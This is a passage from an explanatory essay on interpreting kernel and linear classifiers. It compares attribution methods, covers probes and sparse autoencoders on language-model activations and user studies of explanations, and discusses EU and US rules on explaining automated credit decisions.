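| LIME, wide neighbourhood | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Shapley, removed factor replaced by 1 | 0.78 | −0.71 |
| Shapley, removed words take their counts from the two training messages | 0.46 | −0.39 |
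| Shapley, removed words take their counts from the ordinary message | 1.07 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation (different scale) | 8 | −4 |

All six explanations count "free" as evidence of spam. They give "winner" a positive number, a negative number or zero, though none of them contains a mistake. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME in effect deletes one word at a time, and deleting "winner" lowers the score slightly. With a wide neighbourhood, LIME also measures the effect of "winner" when "free" is absent, and in that case "winner" counts against spam. Readers of the explanation never see the width setting, σ.

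The Shapley values differ because "removing" a word can be defined in more than one way. Mohammadi and colleagues' version needs no background data, so everyone who applies it to this classifier gets the same numbers. But it sets the removed word's factor to 1, which means a perfect match. The word is therefore treated as matching both the spam example and the ordinary example at once, which no message can do.

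Another common version fills in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose that "free" and "winner" always appear equally often, and that the classifier still gives "free" a weight of 1 and ignores "winner". For the message at (3, 3), the count of "winner" reveals the count of "free", so each word gets 0.5, and half the credit goes to a word that the classifier never uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem in general. This version may still suit someone studying the data, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses should avoid it.

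Relevance propagation also makes a hidden comparison. A setting between 0 and 1 determines whether it measures each feature from zero or from the midpoint between the support vectors. The table uses the midpoint, which gives "winner" a score of −4. Measuring from zero would give it 4. Bley and colleagues rescale their features so that zero is the average, which makes the choice less arbitrary, and they choose the setting by a rule based on the kernel's width.

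The practical response is to choose the comparison first and print it with the explanation. For example, a lender can state that it compared the applicant with accepted applicants, and the applicant can then dispute that comparison.

### Which way would a change go?

If the sender of the message at (4, 1) adds one more "winner", the score rises from 0.07 to 0.37, even though four of the six attributions for "winner" are negative. Each attribution measures the one "winner" already in the message against whatever the method puts in its place, so it doesn't show what adding another would do. With a linear classifier, a reader can work that out by dividing the contribution by the difference from the average, which gives the weight, but no such calculation is guaranteed to work with a curved classifier.

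Bilodeau and colleagues examine whether a person can tell from a feature's attribution alone if raising that feature near the case would raise the score, or if changing it would have any effect. They prove that no rule for reading the attributions beats guessing in the worst case, provided that the possible models are varied enough and the attribution method is complete and linear. For example, if a rule correctly gives "yes" at least 80% of the time on every model where yes is right, there must be some model where no is right and the rule gives "no" at most 20% of the time.

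An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 0 in the case being explained and 5 in every comparison case. Two models both give a score of 1 when the feature is 0 and a score of 0 when it is 5, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both. But near 0, one model's score rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. The attribution depends on the model's score at 5, which has no bearing on how a small change from 0 would affect the score.

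The theorem requires models that can take any shape near the case and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks can do this, but linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't cover linear support vector machines. Gaussian classifiers have smooth scores, so they never exactly match the sharp-cornered functions in the proof. With enough support vectors, though, they can closely approximate any continuous function, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid the problem. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, the plain gradient or PKeX-Shapley as they stand, since none of them is complete in the required sense.

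A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the real effect with the one the attributions implied. Shapley values and a related method, Integrated Gradients, were close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The tests did not include support vector machines, and the good results for gradients came from models that were probably quite simple.

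Bilodeau and colleagues describe this mistake in a study of cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' measured survival, but a zero can also result from effects that cancel each other out.

Their remedy is to change the input and run the classifier again, for example by adding one more "winner" to an email to see whether it matters. If a feature may move by 5% and the score changes no faster than the feature, their formula implies that five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 1% or more. But for ten features changing together, they estimate about 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing each feature alone needs far fewer trials, but it misses combinations. If a filter flags any email that contains "free" or "winner", deleting only one of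 those words from an email that contains both doesn't change the result.

### Reasons that come with a guarantee

Some questions about a decision have true-or-false answers and don't require choosing comparison cases. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work out how hard it is to answer four such questions when every feature is yes or no.

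Suppose a linear filter adds 3 for "free", 2 for "winner" and 1 for "click", subtracts 2 for "meeting", and has a constant of −2.5. An email with the first three words and no "meeting" scores 3.5. The *smallest change* that reverses the class can be found by flipping features one at a time, starting with the one that lowers the score most. Deleting "free" leaves 0.5, and deleting "winner" as well gives −1.5, so reversing the class takes two changes.

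A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that guarantees the class whatever the other features are. "Free" and "winner" together are a sufficient reason, because the score is still 0.5 without "click" and with "meeting" added. We can use the same ranking to find a smallest sufficient reason, but there may be more than one. "Free" and the absence of "meeting" also guarantee a score of at least 0.5, so a company could truthfully give either reason.

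| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the class? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give this class? | Hard exactly, fast approximately | Fast | Hard, even approximately |

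"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method is fast in every case, if the standard assumptions of complexity theory are right. Both terms describe worst cases, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that these define interpretability. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable.

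All the advantages in the first column apply to a linear support vector machine. Barceló and colleagues do not cover kernels, but the advantages disappear quickly when kernels are used. If the filter includes products of two words, checking a sufficient reason means finding the lowest value of a quadratic function of yes-or-no variables, which is hard in general.

Even an explanation that a computer finds at once may be too long for a person to use. For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 yes-or-no features, all with equal weight, and predict the class that most of them favour. If 550 features of a case favour the predicted class, reversing the prediction requires changing at least 51 of them, and the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction contains 501.

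## What changes when the inputs are a neural network's internal activations?

The spam filter has too many weights for a person to take in, but each one belongs to a word. Many classifiers now use inputs that have no names. An engineer runs documents or images through a large neural network, which turns each one into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and then trains a support vector machine or another simple classifier on these embeddings.

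Embeddings can improve accuracy a great deal. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), a support vector machine did much better with a language model's embeddings of patients' records than with a table of clinical features. Part of the gain reflects the support vector machine's weakness with such tables, since a decision-tree method, which handles missing values and mixed data types, did well with the table alone.

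A flat boundary is often enough when the embedding is good. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) used 64-dimensional embeddings to tell cultivated land from other land, and its linear classifier was almost as accurate as a large collection of decision trees. The classifier's list of weights is about as long as the 64-gene lists that worked for the two cancer data sets, but the coordinates of an embedding, unlike genes, have no descriptions to look up. The information about the classes is also spread over all 64 coordinates rather than concentrated in one or two.

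### Probes

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers also train classifiers on these activations. Such a classifier, called a *probe*, is small and usually linear.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives an example in which the activations have 2,560 dimensions. The researchers gave a language model programming tasks and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything. They trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. On new tasks, the probe had an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

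Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might have been relying partly on length. An analyst can't start by looking at the weight on length, because length isn't one of the 2,560 coordinates, though any of them may partly reflect it. The researchers therefore also made a version of the data that kept only the part of each coordinate that prompt length didn't predict.

Companies already use probes to monitor their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The language model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes far less computation than having a second language model check every request.

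Using word counts instead of activations would give each input a readable name again, but the classifier may be less accurate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares the two kinds of input for identifying which capabilities a user's request calls for. A probe on a language model's activations got all three labels right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 83.3% for a classifier using word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the figures fell to 60.5% and 38.6%, respectively.

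A successful probe shows that a flat boundary separates the classes in the activations, but the language model may not use the direction that separates them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes this about its own probes.

### Turning the axes

A probe's weights are hard to interpret, however few there are, because rotating the activations and the weight vector together changes the individual weights but not the scores. Suppose we rotate the two messages at (1, 1) and (3, 3) by 45° clockwise around the origin. They move to (1.41, 0) and (4.24, 0), and the same rotation takes the weight vector from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0). The scores are still −1 and 1, and the margin is still 1.41. But the two weights were equal before the rotation, and now the second is zero, so the second coordinate has no effect on the score. A 90° rotation would give weights of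 (0.5, −0.5), which would make the second coordinate look like evidence for the opposite class.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation R preserves lengths and angles, so it also preserves dot products:

(Rw)·(Rx) + b = w·x + b

Rotating the coordinate system leaves every case's score and distance to the boundary unchanged, but it can turn the weights into any list with the same sum of squares. With 2,560 coordinates, a rotation can put all the weight on a single coordinate or spread it equally over all of them.

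Retraining a support vector machine on rotated data doesn't show which axes are meaningful. Ordinary training penalises only the length of the weight vector, so it would produce the same weights, rotated. With a Gaussian kernel, the coefficients would not change, because they depend only on the distances between cases, which rotation preserves. Some other choices do depend on the axes, such as using an absolute-value penalty or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. But an engineer can make these choices with any axes, so they don't give the axes a meaning.

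Someone could also rotate word counts, but the new axes would be mixtures such as 0.71 × "free" + 0.71 × "winner". Anyone would prefer the original axes because each one corresponds to a word, which is also the only reason the spam filter's weights are readable. For activations, there is usually no such reason to prefer one set of axes. An engineer can generally rotate the activations that pass between a language model's layers, adjust the layers to match, and get the same text out, so no one can tell from the model's behaviour which axes were the original ones.

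### More concepts than dimensions

Suppose each concept in a language model had its own direction, all of them perpendicular to one another but at an angle to the axes. Someone who found the right rotation would then have a readable list, with one weight per concept. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this situation from *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 perpendicular directions, so under superposition some directions must overlap and no rotation can give every concept its own axis. (Papers on superposition call the concepts "features", but they are not the inputs of the classifier.)

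Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. We read the concepts back from a point by taking its dot product with each direction and replacing negative results with zero.

| Concepts present | Dot products | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
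| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered exactly, two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out, so the arrangement is useful if the concepts rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether training produces such arrangements, using small networks that had to pass a long list of values through a shorter one and then recover the original list. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks did represent more concepts than they had dimensions when most of the values were zero.

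High-dimensional spaces have room for many concepts because random directions in them are nearly perpendicular. In 2,560 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.02. Even among a million such directions, the closest two would have a dot product of only about 0.14. But the overlaps add up, so 100 other concepts present at full strength typically shift the reading of any one concept by about 0.2.

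If large language models work this way, each coordinate partly encodes many concepts, so a probe's weight on it doesn't correspond to any one of them.

### A dictionary of directions

A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to supply the missing names. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations.
2. Choose how many directions the dictionary will have, usually many times the number of coordinates.
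3. Train an encoder, which turns each activation x into one number per direction, nearly all of them zero.
4. At the same time, train the directions themselves, so that adding them up in those amounts gives back something close to x. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero amounts.
5. Show another language model some texts in which a direction is strongly active and some in which it isn't, and have it write a label.

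Researchers can check a label by having a language model use it to predict how active the direction will be in new texts, then comparing the predictions with the real values.

With z₁ to z_M for the amounts, u₁ to u_M for the directions and c for a constant, the result is

x = z₁u₁ + … + z_Mu_M + c + error

Taking the dot product of both sides with a probe's weight vector w rewrites the probe in terms of the dictionary:

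w·x = z₁(w·u₁) + … + z_M(w·u_M) + w·c + w·error

For example, the weight on the direction u labelled "living rooms" is w·u. A rotation doesn't change this number, because it turns w and u together. So the rewritten list solves the rotation problem, as long as the labels are right and the last, unlabelled term is small.

### Two tests of the dictionaries

Researchers can also train a new probe on the amounts z and let it use only a few of them. Two teams tested such probes in 2025, reasoning that if the directions correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

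Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 dictionary directions whose average activity differed most between the classes. They also trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, directly on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, first choosing from only the ordinary methods and then from those methods plus the dictionary probes.

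With plenty of balanced training data, a dictionary probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. They gave no meaningful gain when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On average, they also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

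One apparent success of the dictionary probes depended on a weak comparison. They beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks when they could use the whole text, up from 2.2% when they used only its last token. Taking the largest value of each coordinate over the text, the obvious equivalent for ordinary probes, worked poorly, as one would expect if single coordinates mean little. After the researchers gave ordinary probes a better way to combine information across the text, the dictionary probes won on only 8.7% of tasks.

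Some labels would also have misled a reader about what the probe responds to. The direction labelled as mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the direction was not active at all for the French phrase. Another direction, labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989.

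Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some that used new tricks to get round a model's refusals and some that only looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these. A probe using the best single dictionary direction could not fit the training data. A probe using around 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds of prompt.

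The unlabelled error term contained information that the ordinary probe was using. When the team trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on new kinds. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. They acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a short list of concepts.

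Dictionaries were more useful for finding faults in the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best directions responded to question marks, which worked because only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data before training the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have used the same shortcut, so their comparison somewhat understates the dictionary's value.

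Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a task that involved telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A direction that was mostly active on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find the fault without a dictionary, by running the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where its highest scores were on punctuation. This method works whatever the axes are, because a rotation leaves every score unchanged.

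### Dictionaries and neurons in 2026

Nobody knows the true concepts in a large language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true concepts were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those concepts but reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions. Different dictionaries for the same model can also disagree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, much as the lists of breast cancer genes did.

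Other researchers have returned to neurons, the values inside each layer to which a language model applies a nonlinear function one at a time. The axes do matter here, because rotating these values would change the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that descriptions of a model's computations can be as sparse when they use neurons as when they use dictionary directions.

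In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and disputed that superposition explains why neurons had seemed so hard to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. His earlier project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL and used a different standard, so thezvi warns against comparing the two figures in *I Can See Everything*. In a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

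Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both 2025 tests, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does.

The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a vague description could do well. All of the researchers work at Goodfire, so independent tests would be more convincing.

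Most current probes don't use neurons as their inputs, so these descriptions don't explain their weights. An engineer could train a new probe on neurons, and each weight would then correspond to a neuron with a description. But GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, about 160 times as many as the spam filter has words. Some of the largest weights might also belong to neurons that, like the heartbeat channel, only cancel noise in others.

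## Which explanations can people use, and which does the law require?

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers who test explanations on people measure at least three outcomes: whether people feel that they understand the model, whether they can predict its output, and whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

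### Finding a bad classifier

Some of the most encouraging results come from experiments with support vector machines. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME's explanations of the two classifiers described earlier, which sort posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. The original classifier relied on header words, and the other was retrained without many of them. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the original, even though it did worse on web pages.

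The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They compared the two classifiers' explanations of their predictions for six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The test had four versions, with 100 people each. Two used LIME, and the other two used a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the class changes. People were good at finding the better classifier in every version, but they did better with LIME.

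People also chose much better when a program picked the documents than when the documents were random. Six random posts may all show the same header word, so in half of the versions the program picked documents whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible. It treated a word as more important if the word had large weights in many explanations, and it repeatedly added the document whose explanation had the highest total importance among words not yet covered.

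In another experiment, people repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten documents and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained a classifier for each worker, then repeated this twice with five new people for each classifier, which produced 10, then 50, then 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. With documents chosen by the program, people removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words. The repaired classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

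The researchers also trained a deliberately bad classifier, a logistic regression on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

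All these classifiers had faults that a person could recognise from a few words or a patch of snow. A short list of features would not reveal a fault spread over hundreds of weak ones. The students saw only a bad classifier, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separated the outcomes more carefully, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, so the task involved amounts rather than classes. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used two of the facts for some people and all eight for others, and only some people could see its formula.

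In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 who had no model. The second repeated it with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country. The main results were the same in both:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Guess what the model will predict | People who saw the two-feature formula did best, and people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst |
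| Estimate the price of an ordinary apartment after seeing the prediction | People followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one |
| Correct the model's price for a very unusual apartment | People who saw a formula did worse than people who did not |

The unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so in the first experiment it priced the apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The formula showed the cause of the mistake, yet people who could see it gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

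People's confidence in the model didn't match how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. On ordinary apartments, everyone with a model would have done better on average by copying its prediction.

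The other two experiments looked for the cause. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, some of the 800 participants got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Once again, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among participants who got the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

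They suggest that software should warn people about unusual cases and hide a model's formula until someone asks for it. With a Gaussian kernel, a lender could base the warning on the distance to the nearest support vector, though this works poorly when all the distances are similar.

The participants were lay people using one kind of model with at most eight features, and experts might do better. The eight-feature model also gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, which may have looked like an error. But larger models often have such weights, so the confusion could easily be worse with 300 features.

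### Feeling informed and relying too much

*Over-reliance* means following a model when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined it with an assistant that explains an AI system's advice in conversation. To measure reliance, the study tracked how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the system's correct one, and how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the system was wrong.

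People who trusted the system more and found the explanations more useful did better on the first measure and worse on the second, and the two effects cancelled out. The study concludes that people may have over-relied on the system more partly because they trusted it more and felt they understood it better. These are correlations, so they don't prove that trust caused the increase in over-reliance.

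Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The officer then decides 64 + 10 = 74 applications correctly. If persuasive explanations raise these rates to 90% and 80%, the total rises to 72 + 4 = 76, still below the 80 the officer would get by accepting every answer. The officer is two points more accurate but now catches only four of the classifier's 20 mistakes instead of ten.

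### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

A refused applicant wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what she can do about it. She doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the classifier.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

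A credit agency may have to give an applicant this information even if another company turned her down. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract.

The CJEU explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight in her score. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

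An expert for the Vienna court wanted her to have the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and its explanation must let the person understand which of their data it used. For a credit profile, the national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different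 result.

The results on apartment prices support the Court's view of formulas, since people who saw a formula with only eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output. The ruling also seems to bar companies from explaining a decision with a surrogate's rule that the classifier didn't follow, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did. But it sets no minimum fidelity and doesn't specify which of the different attributions a kernel classifier allows should be used.

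A formula can still help someone check whether a short explanation is true. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't deny access as a rule when a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did.

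### The AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR's right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses a system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must give the explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

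It is unclear whether a refused applicant can already use this right. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed part of the Act because technical standards and national supervision were late. For uses such as credit scoring, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

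The amended *Article 113* applies these later dates to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable.

But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The developer's duty to give the lender the information needed for an explanation is in Section 2, so it doesn't apply yet either. An applicant refused by a computer in late 2026 has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

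### Principal reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the minimum score. The rule's official commentary has long said that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

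The commentary has allowed lenders that use scoring systems to pick the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 6 for credit card use. If people who only just passed average 14 and 8, her larger shortfall is in income. If all applicants average 15 and 14, her larger shortfall is in card use. As with Shapley values, the main reason can depend on the comparison.

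The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, had also issued guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders to give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) told them not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if it did not contain the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*.

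The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a kernel classifier still has to give the principal reasons. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself instead of the withdrawn guidance. It also predicts that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will keep shaping companies' obligations.

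### A refused applicant

Suppose a European bank uses a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, 300 features and 5,000 support vectors, and it automatically refuses a woman's loan application. The complete formula contains 1.5 million feature values from 5,000 earlier applicants. Sending it to her would reveal other people's data and give her nothing she could use. An attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to the decision, would have 300 entries, and the four largest might change with the baseline used for comparison.

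The bank can instead change one feature and run the classifier again. With the other 299 features fixed, each support vector adds a bump to the score, centred on that earlier applicant's income. Its height depends on how similar the two applicants are in other respects. Suppose that for this applicant the bumps and the constant add up to

f = exp(−(m − 4)²/2) − exp(−(m − 2)²/2) − 0.1

where m is her yearly income in tens of thousands of euros. Her income is €28,000.

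| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | −0.34 | Refused |
| €31,000 | 0.02 | Approved |
| €40,000 | 0.76 | Approved |
| €60,000 | 0.03 | Approved |
| €70,000 | −0.09 | Refused |

The bank could write to her:

> A computer refused your application without human involvement. It used the information about your income, work, debts and past payments listed on the next page. It would have approved the loan if your income had been €31,000 instead of €28,000 and everything else had been the same. You can contact us if any of this information is wrong or if you want a person to review the decision.

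The letter is short, and the bank can check the sentence about income by running the classifier once. If the bank missed some of the applicant's overtime pay, she knows that correcting the error could change the result. If the bank has her income right, she knows roughly how far short it fell.

A sentence of this kind is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The CJEU had this in mind when it mentioned variations in a person's data, although a national court would still have to decide whether such an explanation is enough in a particular case. An American lender would also have to give the principal reasons for the decision.

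### What a counterfactual leaves out

The classifier would approve this applicant at incomes from about €31,000 to €61,000, but refuse her at €70,000. None of the support vectors that resemble her in other ways has an income that high, so the bumps fade and the negative constant makes the total negative. A bank would surely regard this refusal as a fault. The letter is true but omits the upper limit, so she may assume that any income above €31,000 would have been enough. The bank should therefore test a range of incomes before it writes "at least €31,000".

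Keeping everything else the same is also hard in practice. If she takes a better-paid job, her time with her current employer falls to zero, which may lower the score the classifier gives her. The letter describes a past decision, so it doesn't guarantee approval next year, when the bank may have retrained the classifier.

A change that would reverse a decision may not involve the main reason for it. Suppose a linear classifier lowers an applicant's score by 3 for missed payments and by 0.3 for her income, and her other features raise it to −0.2, just below the cutoff of 0. A modest rise in income would get her approved, and a lender could truthfully tell her so. But the missed payments lowered her score ten times as much as her income did, so an American lender that left them out would not be giving the principal reason.

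Many different counterfactuals may be true. Testing 20 values of each of the 300 features takes 6,000 runs, which is easy. Testing every pair of features this way takes about 18 million runs, and every set of three about 36 billion. If the classifier would have approved her with either a different income or a different postcode, the bank might prefer to mention only income, and a rule that required only one true counterfactual would allow that.

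Sometimes no short counterfactual exists. Ribeiro and colleagues found that changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the decisions of tree models. The same can happen when a classifier adds up many weak features. Suppose a linear classifier has 300 features, each measured in standard deviations and given a weight of 0.05, and an applicant scores 0.4 below the decision boundary. To reach the nearest point on the boundary, she would have to change all 300 features by about 0.027 standard deviations each. If she changed only one feature, she would have to move it by eight standard deviations, which is rarely possible. If she changed features by one standard deviation each, she would have to change eight of them. The bank could truthfully tell her that she fell slightly short on many features, but it could not name a single one for her to fix.

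## What can an audit establish without seeing the boundary?

Auditors usually start by measuring a classifier's accuracy on cases it was not trained on. A classifier can do well on this test while relying on something irrelevant. The best-known example is a support vector machine that recognised horses.

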